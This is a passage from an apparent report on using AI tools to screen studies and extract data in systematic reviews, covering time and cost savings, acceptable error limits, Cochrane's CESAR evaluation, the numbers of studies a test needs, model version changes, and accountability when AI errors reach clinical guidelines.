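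| Model fees | $0 | about $350 | $200 |

If the rest of the review takes 540 hours, in line with the 881-hour simulation, the total with two humans is 1,080 hours. Replacing one of them saves 142 hours, or 13%, and triage saves 311 hours, or 29%. Triage also loses more eligible records in this example (6.6 of 100, compared with 1.7 for two humans), and the budget doesn't account for these losses.

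The human–AI pair saves only 31% of the time spent on titles and abstracts because it has about 1,400 disagreements to settle, compared with about 960 for two humans. Most of the human–AI disagreements are over ineligible records that the AI included. If a person could settle each disagreement in one minute instead of five, the total saving would rise from 142 hours to about 236.

The saving depends just as much on reading speed. Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues found reported times ranging from 21 seconds to nearly 8 minutes per abstract. At 30 seconds, replacing a reviewer would save only about 59 hours. In a small review with 1,000 records, 30 full texts and 10 included studies, replacing a reviewer would save about 22 hours of screening and extraction but require 40 hours of preparation, unless the team could reuse instructions from an earlier review.

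Model fees are small by comparison. A more powerful model than o3-mini could cost much more, but even at ten times the assumed price, fees for the human–AI arrangement would be about $3,500, the cost of 44 hours of staff time. Subscriptions to review software would be extra.

### What delay costs

Rose and colleagues cite an estimate that about a quarter of reviews are out of date within two years of publication. But of the 8,477 Cochrane reviews that Li and colleagues studied, 64.3% had never been updated, and the median interval between updates for the rest was 57.2 months. Some of these reviews were recent or covered settled questions, but others probably left doctors relying on old evidence.

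Many planned reviews are never published. Cochrane withdrew 10% of its protocols, and only 51% of 1,365 protocols for animal reviews led to a published review. Teams give up for many reasons, including lost funding and authors who change jobs, so cheaper screening would save only some of these projects. Some questions must also have gone unreviewed because the work looked too expensive, but we can't count them because nobody wrote a protocol.

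Delay can create more work too. Agencies that assess new drugs and devices require a company's latest search for studies to be no more than three to six months old when it submits its evidence. A company whose review takes a year has to search again and screen the new records.

Saving staff hours will not necessarily get a review published much sooner. The 142 hours in the budget are less than four weeks of one person's full-time work, but a typical Cochrane review takes more than two years. Most of that time must go on other things, such as waiting for peer review or for authors who are busy with other jobs. In Norway, reviews that used AI as recommended took 27.6 weeks on average, compared with 28.2 weeks for reviews without it.

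AI may help more when a team updates a review, because the team has already written the instructions and can test them against its own earlier decisions. It would not have to repeat most of the 40 hours of preparation, and might be able to screen new studies every month instead of every five years.

### Teams with only one reviewer

Some teams cannot afford a second human reviewer. Even the review that cited the $141,194.80 figure, by researchers at Roche and the London School of Economics, used a single reviewer to screen its 11,872 titles and abstracts. For such a team, AI adds work rather than saving it, but it improves accuracy for little money.

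Under the budget's assumptions, one person would need 167 hours to read all 10,000 abstracts. A second person would add 247 hours, including the time to settle disagreements. An AI checker would flag about 950 of the first person's rejections. Rechecking those would take 79 hours at five minutes each, or 16 hours at one minute each, plus the time to prepare the instructions. In the example, the flagged records include 12 of the 13 eligible ones the first person missed.

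### What the second human contributes besides decisions

A second human helps clarify vague criteria and also learns about the subject by reading. In Egan and colleagues' experiment, the researcher without AI spent longer scanning papers at the start (23 hours, compared with 16 for the one with AI) but then selected studies faster, which the team attributed to deeper engagement with the papers. The government departments that commissioned the reviews also judged this researcher's first draft stronger, and it needed 18 hours of revisions, compared with 27 for the AI-assisted draft.

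The second reviewer is often a junior colleague who learns to judge studies by comparing decisions with someone more experienced. Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues found that inexperience and a lack of subject knowledge slow reviews down. A team that gives all of the second reviewer's work to AI may save hours now but later have too few people who can resolve disagreements or recognize a model's mistakes.

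A team can keep part of this benefit by having two humans screen the first 500 records before AI replaces one of them. Under the budget's assumptions, this would reduce the 142 hours saved by about 6.5. The team could also use the agreed decisions as a first test of the AI's instructions.

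## How many errors are tolerable, and how can a tool be shown to meet the limit?

Flemyng (2026) acknowledges in *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools* that reviewers have not agreed on how many errors an AI tool may make. Cochrane still had to choose limits for CESAR, a study that tests AI tools in Cochrane reviews. Those limits only determine when to drop a tool. Showing that a tool is good enough is harder because many reviews contain too few eligible studies for a convincing test.

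### Two possible standards

A team could require one human reviewer working with AI to do no worse than two humans, or it could set a fixed limit, such as finding at least 95% of the eligible studies.

The main argument for the first standard is that doctors and guideline panels already rely on reviews by two humans. Rejecting a human–AI pair that misses no more studies than a human pair wastes reviewers' time without protecting anyone. The standard also adjusts to the difficulty of the question. In the gaze review, each human screener missed about 17% of the eligible records, so a tool that missed 10% would have been an improvement but would have failed a requirement to find 95%. Cochrane reproduces guidance from the RAISE initiative that gives "comparable to human performance" as an example of adequate performance.

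However, to use this standard, a team has to measure how well human reviewers perform, which means doing the work twice in the review where it hoped to save effort. The result also depends on which reviewers the tool is compared with. Otto-SR looked impressive partly because the researchers in its comparison found only 81.7% of the eligible studies.

A standard of "no worse than two humans" also needs a margin, because no test can show that two methods are exactly equal. If two humans miss 3% of studies and the margin is five percentage points, a human working with an AI tool could pass while missing 8%, nearly three times as many.

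With a fixed error limit, a weak human comparison can't make a poor tool look acceptable. A fixed limit also suits guideline panels, who need to know whether the review found the evidence, whoever did the screening. But the limit is hard to choose, because one that is too strict will rule out tools that are better than the reviewers they would replace.

How accurate the AI must be depends on its role, whichever standard a team chooses. Suppose a team will accept losing 5% of eligible studies at abstract screening, and each human misses 13%. If errors are independent and people settle every disagreement correctly, an AI second reviewer needs to find only about 62% of the eligible studies, because the human finds most of the others. If the AI instead screens first and two humans review only the studies it keeps, it needs to find about 97%. A single limit for both roles would therefore be too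 strict for one or too lenient for the other.

### When a missed study changes the answer

The harm from a missed study depends on how much weight it would have had and how far its result differs from the rest. If *w* is the study's share of the weight in a meta-analysis, *m* the pooled result with the study included and *x* the study's own result, leaving it out changes the pooled result by

w / (1 − w) × (m − x)

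This holds for the simplest kind of meta-analysis, in which each study's weight depends only on its precision.

Suppose three trials of a painkiller each have 50 people per group and a standard deviation of 11.1, as in the earlier extraction example. The drug reduces pain by 4 points more than placebo in two trials and by 2 points less in the third. The pooled benefit is 2.0 points (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 4.5), so the review reports no clear benefit. If the team misses the third trial, the pooled benefit rises to 4.0 points (0.9 to 7.1), and the drug appears to work.

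Now suppose there are forty trials of the same size with an average benefit of 2.0 points. Losing the same unfavourable trial would raise the average to only 2.1, which is too small a change to alter a recommendation.

A tool that misses 5% of studies at random will lose at least one study in 87% of reviews with forty studies, but in only 14% of reviews with three. The loss usually won't matter in a large review, but it will in a few small ones. A tool's average sensitivity doesn't show this difference. Large reviews can also be vulnerable, because only three of forty trials may report a particular side effect.

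There is little direct evidence on how often missed studies change conclusions. Wagner, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues (2017), in *Trading certainty for speed*, cite earlier research in which shorter literature searches missed studies but had little effect on pooled results. This is only partly reassuring for AI screening, because a search of fewer databases misses studies that are hard to find, while an AI screener could misjudge the abstract of a large trial in a well-known journal. Missed studies substantially changed the findings in three of seven human screenings that Waffenschmidt and colleagues collected.

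Many people accept AI on condition that it leaves a review's conclusions unchanged, but Gartlehner writes in *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?* that nobody has yet quantified the risk of AI changing them.

### How much risk decision-makers accept

In 2016, Wagner and colleagues asked 325 guideline developers and health policy decision-makers how much risk of a wrong answer they would accept in return for a faster review. The survey covered three situations: an expensive drug for a chronic infection, a vaccine against a type of cancer, and new drugs to prevent heart disease. In each case, respondents could have a rapid review in 3 months or a systematic review in 18 months. They had to assume that the systematic review would certainly be right.

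The median respondent accepted a 10% risk, and half of the answers fell between 5% and 15%. For the heart disease drugs, the median was 6.5%. Guideline developers were more cautious, with a median of 6% across the three situations. Individual answers ranged from 0% to 50%.

These percentages refer to wrong answers, so a team can't use them directly as limits on missed studies. It can convert them by assuming a worst case, in which a review has three trials and missing any one would change the answer. The reviewers would then need a 96.5% chance of finding each trial to keep the risk of a wrong answer at 10%, and a 98% chance to keep it at the guideline developers' 6%. Two humans who together miss 1.7% of studies would meet both limits. An AI that screened alone and missed 5% would meet neither, because the review would reach a wrong answer 14% of the time. Most reviews depend less on each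 trial, so the true requirement is usually lower.

The survey's respondents were also accepting risk to save 15 months, whereas replacing one reviewer in the earlier budget saved only 142 hours. People might accept much less risk for that much smaller saving. Wagner and colleagues did not ask patients or practising clinicians, and their sample was not random.

A newer survey, reported in *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI* (Flemyng, 2025), asked specifically about AI and received answers from 92 people with an interest or experience in the field. The summary figures for the sensitivity they expected with AI were 85% to 92.5% for screening and 95% for data extraction. These percentages are rough because some respondents were unsure what precision and recall meant in the questions. Respondents expected more accurate searching and screening in systematic reviews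 than in other types of review. They supported using AI as long as no error affected the findings.

### How CESAR works

CESAR, short for Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-)Automated Review Methods, takes place within 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. Cochrane and the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, fund it. Gartlehner, who led the study of extraction with Claude, is also CESAR's principal investigator.

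For abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction, the study compares conventional human work with a semi-automated version, in which people work with an AI tool, and a fully automated version. In the conventional version, two trained researchers complete each step independently (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026, *Cochrane evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)*). The extraction comparison is therefore closer to Cochrane's rule for outcome data than the one in the Claude study, where a second person only checked the first person's work.

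*Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, Gartlehner's slides for an April 2026 National Academies webinar, gives more detail. The researchers choose reviews for convenience, then assign tools to them by block randomization, which keeps the number of reviews per tool roughly equal. They measure accuracy, ease of use and the time from the start of a task to a verified result. They also run each fully automated task ten times in one day to see how much a tool's answers vary.

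They also grade errors by their likely consequences, using the Claude study's definition of a major error. A moderate error may affect how people interpret the data but would not lead to a wrong conclusion. An inconsequential difference would probably not affect the interpretation or the conclusion. The researchers then examine how the errors change the meta-analyses and the ratings of how certain the evidence is. This should provide the missing evidence on how often an AI's mistakes change a review's answer, though 15 reviews may include only a few such changes.

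Cochrane chose the first two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 proposals. Cochrane explains that 18 of the tools met basic requirements, such as being available, affordable and already evaluated in some way. Seven advisers reviewed the nine highest-scoring tools, removed two because their developers had published no evaluations, and ranked the rest. The five ranked below the top two are in reserve. Cochrane judged all the tools on information from their developers and did not try them itself. It also excluded tools that carry out several tasks in a row without human oversight, so even the fully automated results will provide little evidence about leaving an entire review to AI.

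RTI International, the American research institute where Gartlehner works, has a partnership with Nested Knowledge and invested in the company in 2024. Gartlehner discloses this in the slides and declares no personal interest in either tool. Cochrane says it asked for declarations of interest and considered whether any should prevent it from testing a tool. The disclosure matters because CESAR depends partly on judgment, though it doesn't show that anyone favoured Nested Knowledge. People can disagree about whether an error is major or moderate, and a few such decisions could take a tool past a limit. Not telling adjudicators which tool made an error would be a good safeguard.

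Cochrane planned interim analyses for mid-2026. In September, Cochrane (2026) still expected findings later in the year. Neither interim nor final results had appeared by early December.

### What the stopping limits allow

At each interim analysis, the researchers drop a tool if its measured result misses one limit or if the upper end of its 95% confidence interval misses another. The limits for data extraction changed between Gartlehner's slides in April and Flemyng's article in June.

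| Measure | Drop if the measured result is | Drop if the upper confidence limit is |
|---|---|---|
| Screening sensitivity | below 80% | below 95% |
| Specificity, full texts only | below 50% | below 60% |
| Extraction sensitivity, April | below 90% | below 98% |
| Extraction sensitivity, June | below 92% | below 97% |
| Major extraction errors, April | above 3% | above 2.5% |
| Major extraction errors, June | above 3% | above 2% |

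The screening limits come from the survey of users. About three quarters of respondents expected a sensitivity above 80%, and only about a quarter expected more than 95%. The limits are therefore a fair summary of what users want, but the survey doesn't show that 80% is the point at which a review becomes safe.

CESAR calls the second limit a noninferiority margin, which could mislead people who know the term from drug trials. In those trials, a new treatment passes only if even the unfavourable end of its confidence interval meets the margin. CESAR keeps a tool in the study if the favourable end meets it, so staying in the study is weak evidence that the tool works.

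When there are few eligible studies, the method used to calculate a confidence interval can decide whether a tool is kept. Suppose a tool finds 17 of 20 eligible studies, or 85%. By the exact method, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 62% to 96.8%. The upper limit is above 95%, so the tool stays in use, even though it may be missing more than a third of eligible studies. By Wilson's method, which is also common, the upper limit is 94.8%, so the tool would be dropped.

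The next table shows how often tools of different quality would pass both screening limits, using the exact method.

| Eligible studies in the test | Fewest the tool must find | Chance of staying if it misses 20% | If it misses 10% | If it misses 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 41% | 87% | 98% |
| 50 | 44 | 10% | 77% | 99% |
| 200 | 184 | almost 0 | 21% | 98% |

With 20 eligible studies, a tool that misses one in five has a 41% chance of being kept. The rule seldom removes a good tool, which is sensible early in a study, but it needs far more than 20 eligible studies to remove mediocre ones. Review updates may not supply that many, because their searches often cover only the years since the last version. The two updates of the anhedonia review added one and two eligible studies, respectively.

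The second limit for major errors is harder to interpret. The upper confidence limit is the most favourable value compatible with the data for sensitivity, but the least favourable for errors. Taken literally, the June rule would drop a tool that made no major errors in 100 items, because its upper limit would be 3.6%. Flemyng describes the second limit as a test of the most optimistic estimate, so the researchers presumably intend to use the lower limit for errors.

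Human teams might fail the extraction limits too. In the Claude study, the all-human team made major errors in 2.7% of items and left out 6.5% of the data. It would have met both June limits for measured results, but its confidence interval for sensitivity, based on more than 9,000 items, would not have reached 97%. The fixed limits in CESAR may therefore be stricter than its human comparison, and a tool could be dropped for errors that two people also make.

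### How many studies a convincing test needs

A team that wants to leave records unread needs stronger evidence than CESAR's rule provides. It would want to show with 95% confidence that the tool's sensitivity exceeds a chosen value.

If a tool's true sensitivity were exactly 95%, its probability of finding all of *n* eligible studies would be 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% when *n* reaches 59. Finding 59 out of 59 therefore shows, with one-sided 95% confidence, that the tool's sensitivity is above 95%. ("One-sided" means that the calculation sets only a lower limit on sensitivity.) If the tool misses one study, the test must include at least 93 eligible studies to support the same conclusion.

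| Sensitivity to be shown | Eligible studies needed if the tool misses none | If it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 |
| Above 98% | 149 | 236 |

Few of the reviews described so far have enough eligible studies to show a sensitivity of 95%. The anhedonia review, in which GPT-4o kept all 60 studies, is only just large enough by this one-sided measure. The three orthopaedic reviews had at most 15 eligible studies each, and finding all 15 would have shown only that a tool's sensitivity was above 82%.

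Good tools will often fail such a test by chance. A tool that finds 97% of eligible studies on average has only a 17% chance of finding all 59, and one that finds 99% has a 55% chance. To have an 80% chance of showing that a tool with 98% sensitivity exceeds 95%, researchers would need a test that includes about 240 eligible studies and allows a few misses.

Showing that a human–AI pair is no worse than two humans can take even more eligible studies. Suppose each pair misses 3% of eligible studies, and the two pairs mostly miss different ones. For an 80% chance of showing that the human–AI pair's miss rate is less than five percentage points higher, researchers need roughly 145 eligible studies. To show that it is less than two points higher, they need about 900.

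Researchers can reach these numbers by combining reviews, but the result is an average across those reviews. The same model can do well on one review and badly on another, so a tool with an excellent average could still fail on the next review. A team needs evidence from many reviews to choose a tool, and a check within its own review to catch a large failure.

Extraction is easier to test because each article supplies many data items. If a tool's true major-error rate is 1%, a test on about 1,000 items has an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below 2%. At 148 items per article, as in the Claude study, seven articles would supply that many items. But errors in the same article tend to occur together, so a reliable test would need many more articles.

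RAISE lets a team use an LLM-based tool if people verify its output or if the team tests the tool within its own review. In a small review, such a test can't justify much confidence in a screening tool. A team with only 15 eligible studies therefore needs a person to judge the records the AI rejects.

### When the model changes

These calculations all assume that the tool stays the same, but developers often replace the model inside it. The final version of the Claude extraction study, published in December 2025, used models from 2023 and 2024. By December 2026, the leading public models were GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, and none of the comparisons described so far had tested them.

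Reviewers can't safely assume that a newer model will screen records at least as well as the older model that was tested, because a more capable model may apply the criteria more strictly and reject more records. In Huotala and colleagues' tests, the 2026 models missed more eligible records than the older ones did. The assumption may be reasonable for extracting plainly stated facts.

Test records from published reviews also become less useful over time, because a new model's training data may include the reviews' lists of included studies. Using records from reviews still in progress avoids this problem.

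CESAR's design is partly a response to these changes. Gartlehner argues that conventional evaluations may be out of date before anyone uses them. The design copies the platform trials of the COVID-19 pandemic, in which researchers tested several treatments under one protocol and added or dropped some as results came in. If Laser AI does badly, the researchers can replace it with a tool from the reserve list without writing a new protocol or recruiting a new team.

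The platform makes it quicker to start a new test, but it doesn't reduce the number of eligible studies the test needs. If a developer changes the model halfway through, the earlier results come from a version no longer in use. The researchers can combine the results from both versions and hope that they perform alike, or treat the new version as a new tool and start again. With about 15 reviews divided between two tools, starting again could leave very few studies for either version. It is also hard to compare an early tool with a later one, because the later tool works on different reviews, which may be easier or harder.

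Running each task ten times in a day measures random variation in one version of the tool, so it won't reveal changes between versions. A review team needs to know whether the tool it uses in December still behaves like the one researchers tested in June.

One solution is to keep using the version that was tested. A team can do this with a model it runs on its own computers, but usually not with one that a company hosts and may withdraw. Cochrane had hoped to favour open-source tools, partly because their methods are easier to reproduce. Only one open-source tool reached the final seven, and Cochrane didn't select it because it couldn't extract data.

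Teams that use a hosted model can at least record the version and date, as Cochrane's reporting template requires, and repeat a fixed test after every update. They could use a hundred eligible records and several hundred ineligible ones from their earlier reviews, and rerun them with the original instructions. At the 2 cents per abstract assumed in the earlier budget, 500 records would cost about $10. If the old version missed three of the hundred eligible records and the new version misses twelve, the team should not rely on the old validation.

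## Who answers for an AI error that reaches a clinical guideline?

Under current rules, a systematic review's authors answer for its errors, whether a person or an AI made them. The guideline panel that relies on the review answers for its own recommendation. Developers are expected to disclose how their tools work and perform, but it is unclear when they would be liable if an error harmed a patient.

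### From a rejected abstract to a recommendation

Two of the three painkiller trials in the previous section favoured the drug, and the third favoured placebo. Suppose the third trial's abstract is mostly about sleep and never mentions pain, so the AI that the team uses for triage rejects the record and no human reads it.

The loss raises the pooled estimate and makes the evidence look more certain. Many teams rate certainty with GRADE, which has four levels from very low to high. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and raters lower the rating for problems such as imprecise or conflicting results.

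| | All three trials | Without the third trial |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled benefit | 2.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.5 to 4.5 | 0.9 to 7.1 |
| Variation between trials beyond chance (I²) | 59% | 0% |
| Plausible certainty rating | Low | Moderate |
| Plausible recommendation | None | Conditional, in favour of the drug |

With all three trials, raters could lower the certainty rating by one level because the confidence interval includes zero and by another because the trials disagree. If the third trial is left out, the other two agree perfectly, and raters would probably lower the rating by only one level, for the small sample of 200 participants.

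A panel also weighs side effects, cost and what patients want. Four points out of 100 is a small benefit, so the panel might decide against the drug anyway. But if the drug is cheap and safe, the panel could easily recommend it for some patients.

The review authors have the best chance of catching the error. They may find the trial in a register or in the reference list of an older review, or one of them may remember it. Everyone after them works mainly from the review's account of the evidence. Editors see a flow diagram showing how many records were rejected at the abstract stage, but usually not their titles. They can ask how the team tested the AI, which might expose a careless set-up but wouldn't reveal this trial. A peer reviewer who specializes in pain might know the trial, but would have to notice that it was missing. Peer reviewers and editors rarely detect even extraction errors,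 where the wrong number is there to check.

Guideline panels have more people who might know about the missed trial. *Methodology for the Development of the Allergic Rhinitis and Its Impact on Asthma (ARIA)-EAACI 2024–2025 Guidelines* describes a panel of 30 experts who review the evidence summaries, judge each criterion and draft the recommendations. But an evidence summary that omitted the third trial would show them only two consistent trials and a moderate rating. NICE, which writes guidelines for the health service in England, also takes comments from stakeholders on its drafts. The drug's manufacturer probably knows about every trial, but has no commercial reason to point out an unfavourable one.

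### Has this happened?

The best-known case among official health reports is the Trump administration's "MAHA Report" on chronic disease in the United States, released in May 2025. According to Fortune (2025), it cited 522 studies, seven of which did not exist. Weber and Gilbert of the Washington Post found that at least 37 footnotes appeared more than once and that some links contained "oaicite", which they treat as a definitive sign of AI use.

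The White House replaced the seven invented references after the news outlet NOTUS exposed them. Kennard and Manto (2025) report in *‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* that five of the replacements were completely different references and two were real studies by the researchers named in the invented ones. The press secretary blamed "formatting issues" and would not say whether anyone had used AI.

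One of the invented articles supported a claim that 25% to 40% of mild asthma cases were overprescribed medication. The doctor listed as its first author said the claim overgeneralized his research, PolitiFact reports. The corrected version dropped the figures but still said there was evidence of overprescription.

The MAHA report was neither a systematic review nor a clinical guideline, and its errors were easier to find than a wrongly excluded trial. Readers can search for an invented article and discover that it doesn't exist, but they have nothing to look up when a trial is missing. The correction also fell short on accountability because nobody explained how the false references got into the report, so readers can't tell which other claims came about in the same way.

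It is not known whether an AI error has ever changed a clinical guideline. Flemyng and colleagues warn of fabricated outputs in their joint position statement but cite no such case. The lack of known cases is little reassurance, because a missed trial is hard to notice and some teams may not report using AI. *A systematic literature review (SLR) on the adoption of artificial intelligence-assisted SLRS* found 111 health-related reviews that did report using AI, none of which had left the whole review to it. The paper rated 46% of these reviews at high risk of bias but didn't assess reviews done without AI for comparison.

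### What review authors have to do

The 2025 position statement by Flemyng and colleagues sets the rules for authors who publish with Cochrane, JBI, the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence or the Campbell Collaboration, which covers social policy. It makes them accountable for a review's content, methods and findings, including the decision to use AI and its effects on the review. Authors must justify that decision by showing that the tool is sound, suits the review and won't make the conclusions less trustworthy. They should do this when they write the protocol.

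Authors must also report any AI that "makes or suggests judgements". This covers judgements about eligibility, risk of bias, extracted data and the certainty of the evidence, as well as drafting text on what the findings mean for decisions. Authors generally don't need to report using AI for spelling or grammar. Including AI that only makes suggestions is sensible, because people often accept suggestions without checking them properly.

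The statement requires human oversight but doesn't specify how much. Flemyng and Lenkewitz contributed to RAISE, whose recommendations the statement supports. In *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, they imagine a continually updated review of climate change and health, which a national government needs quickly. If a tool performs well enough, they would let it make the decisions on titles and abstracts, provided it flags disagreements and people can audit every decision. A tool that performs less well could only make suggestions. Yet they write that AI should be "a companion, not a replacement".

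The two positions are compatible only if oversight can mean being able to check a decision rather than checking it. Under that definition, the team that missed the painkiller trial could still have been following the rules, as long as it had tested the tool and disclosed its use.

Flemyng and colleagues suggest using AI as a second reviewer in rapid reviews. Responsibility is clearer in that case because a human has judged every record. The statement doesn't explicitly allow or forbid removing the second human from a full review, so a team that did so would have to justify the decision itself.

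### What developers have to disclose

Flemyng and colleagues call on developers to publish a clear account of how their tool works, its terms of use, and their evaluations of it, including details of the data used. Developers should also state the tool's strengths, limitations and possible biases. Thomas and Hair, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, add that development teams should declare their interests and keep monitoring the tool. Reports on a tool should cover its errors and whether others can obtain the data and code.

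Reviewers are supposed to use this information in what RAISE calls a "responsible handover". They examine the tool's purpose, training and test data, terms and documentation, as well as the evidence that it works and whether the team has the skills to use it. Flemyng and Lenkewitz advise teams to consider rejecting a tool if it has no published validation in a relevant context, if people can't audit its output, or if the developer doesn't answer questions. Cochrane was still teaching this framework in October 2026, in *A framework for selecting and using AI tools*.

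Even a cooperative developer may lack some of the information. Many review tools run on another company's language model, and Flemyng and Lenkewitz acknowledge that reviewers know nothing about the training data of such tools. A team therefore can't rule out that the training data included the reviews used to test the model.

RAISE is also voluntary, so a developer who ignores it risks little more than losing customers. Developers who follow it still leave the decisive check to the user. Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis* describes the company's screening tool as validated and "fully traceable", but tells users to verify all of its output or validate the tool within their own review.

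### NICE, WHO and guideline panels

Few of the bodies that use reviews have rules on AI. *A systematic literature review (SLR) on the adoption of artificial intelligence-assisted SLRS* checked the 53 members of an international network of agencies that assess drugs and other health technologies. As of October 2025, only the British, German and Canadian agencies had published guidance on using AI in this kind of work.

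The central principle of *Our position on the use of AI in evidence generation and reporting*, by the British agency NICE, is that AI should augment human involvement and not replace it. Organizations that submit evidence to NICE must declare their use of AI, explain why they chose the method, describe what humans did and report the risks they identified. They remain accountable for everything they submit.

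Under NICE's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) best practice principles* (2025), an agency that uses AI to assess a submission is also still responsible for its final decision, and neither the agency nor the submitting organization can pass accountability to the toolmaker. These principles are advisory and concern economic models. NICE wrote both documents mainly for technology assessments, so they don't settle how its guideline teams should screen studies.

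NICE's position may also change. Sonabend-Friend (2026), in *Guidance and plans for AI at NICE*, says possible future developments include complete literature reviews by AI agents "trusted to perform without human intervention". If that happened, NICE would have to give up its principle of augmentation or explain what human involvement means in a review that no human carried out.

The World Health Organization has discussed the problem but has not set binding rules. WHO's *Artificial intelligence and evidence-informed policy* (2026) warns that the liabilities of developers, policy-makers and those who carry out policies are unclear, which makes it hard to deal with complaints when someone is harmed. It recommends treating AI findings as provisional and including points where a human must approve them.

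The Guidelines International Network, an association of guideline developers, offers more specific advice for panels. *GIN-McMaster Guideline Development Checklist Extension for Integrating Artificial Intelligence* (Marques-Cruz, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes a 49-item checklist published by the network's AI working group. Under the checklist, panels should include AI experts, decide in advance how to resolve disagreements about AI output, and have a policy on conflicts of interest, such as not letting people with a major stake in AI tools help choose the tool.

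An expert in AI on the painkiller panel probably wouldn't know about the missing trial, but could ask whether anyone had read the records the AI rejected. Panels need to ask this themselves when a review comes from a journal that doesn't follow the joint statement, because its authors may not have mentioned AI.

### Can authors answer for decisions they did not make?

One objection to the rules for authors is that they could hold someone accountable just because that person is convenient to blame. The painkiller review's lead author didn't reject the third trial, never saw its abstract and can't inspect the model that rejected it, but would be accountable for thousands of such decisions.

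Defenders of the rules can reply that authors already answer for other people's work. A lead author doesn't reread every abstract an assistant has screened, and can't directly observe the assistant's reasoning. The author answers for choosing a competent assistant, explaining the criteria and checking some of the results. NICE makes a similar comparison with traditional software, whose users are already responsible for the accuracy of what they submit.

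One weakness of the comparison with assistants is that a second reviewer is often a co-author, who shares responsibility for the review and has a reputation to protect. Medical journals generally don't accept AI as an author, so if AI replaces that reviewer, the remaining authors take on the responsibility that a colleague would have shared.

On the other hand, an AI's decisions can be easier to inspect than a person's. Human screeners seldom write down why they rejected an abstract, whereas an LLM can give a reason and a quotation for every record. If the AI recorded "no pain scores reported" for the lost trial, a reviewer could see that this was a poor reason, because an abstract needn't mention every outcome, and retrieve all the records rejected for it. Rescreening 300 such records at a minute each would take five hours. A tired person's slips can't be found this way, because they have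 no common reason.

The reason an AI gives for excluding a study may not be what led to its decision. That is a serious problem for anyone trying to understand the model, but less so for a reviewer, who mainly needs to know whether the stated reason justifies the exclusion. If the AI quotes the abstract, software can confirm that the quotation appears there. But when the AI rejects a record because something is missing, as with the painkiller trial, there is no quotation to check, so people should check those exclusions first.

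Recorded reasons prevent errors only if somebody reads them. In the 10,000-record example, the AI rejects 8,915 records. Reading the reasons at ten seconds each would take about 25 hours, compared with 149 hours for reading the abstracts at a minute each. The reader would miss some errors that the full abstract would reveal, but would have a good chance of noticing a criterion the AI had consistently misread.

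The objection therefore doesn't excuse authors who could have tested the tool and examined its decisions. The objection is much stronger when a tool returns only "include" or "exclude" and keeps no record. Even then, the authors answer for choosing a tool they couldn't check.

Being accountable for an error is also different from being at fault. If a developer changed the model without telling users, or published misleading test results, the authors would still have to correct the review, but the developer would be mostly to blame.

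### Keeping records and correcting errors

To trace an error, a team needs to know exactly what the AI received and what it returned. For each record, the team should save the text it supplied, the full prompt, the model's version and settings, the date, and the AI's answer with its reason and quotation. It should also save the human decision, whether the reviewer had already seen the AI's answer, and the reason for any override. For 10,000 abstracts, all this would probably take up less than 100 megabytes.

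NICE recommends audit logs and version control that link each output to the prompt and model version that produced it. Saving only the prompt isn't enough, because the same model may answer differently next time, as GPT-5.4 did in the gaze review. The company may also have withdrawn the model by the time someone reports an error.

Flemyng and colleagues ask authors to make prompts, outputs and data public where possible. Copyright may prevent a team from publishing abstracts or long quotations, but it could still publish a list of record numbers, decisions and reasons. An outsider could then look up the painkiller trial and find out why it was missing.

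The published review should also report what the humans did. Flemyng and Lenkewitz include steps to "review, verify, or override" AI output in their reporting template. Numbers would be more informative than a general assurance that people checked the results. Marques-Cruz and colleagues set a good example when they used ChatGPT to draft their checklist for guideline panels. They published the prompt and reported that ChatGPT had generated 149 items, of which they removed 117. The final checklist had 49 items, with 13 kept as generated, 19 modified and 17 added by people.

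Suppose a reader tells the authors about the missing painkiller trial six months after publication. If they have a full record, they can find out why the trial was excluded, rescreen the other records rejected for that reason, and redo the meta-analysis and the certainty rating. The journal can then publish a correction, and the guideline panel can reconsider its recommendation.

The correction may never reach the panel, because a journal may not know who has relied on a review. The next update could be years away. Panels should record which version of each review they used and check regularly for corrections. Authors can help by contacting the panels they know have cited their work.

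AI errors also need a correction process that covers every affected review. A human reviewer who misreads a criterion affects only the reviews they worked on, but a fault in a popular model could affect hundreds. If a developer finds that a version wrongly rejects abstracts that don't mention an outcome, it should announce the fault and name the version. Authors and guideline panels can act on the announcement only if each review reports which version it used.
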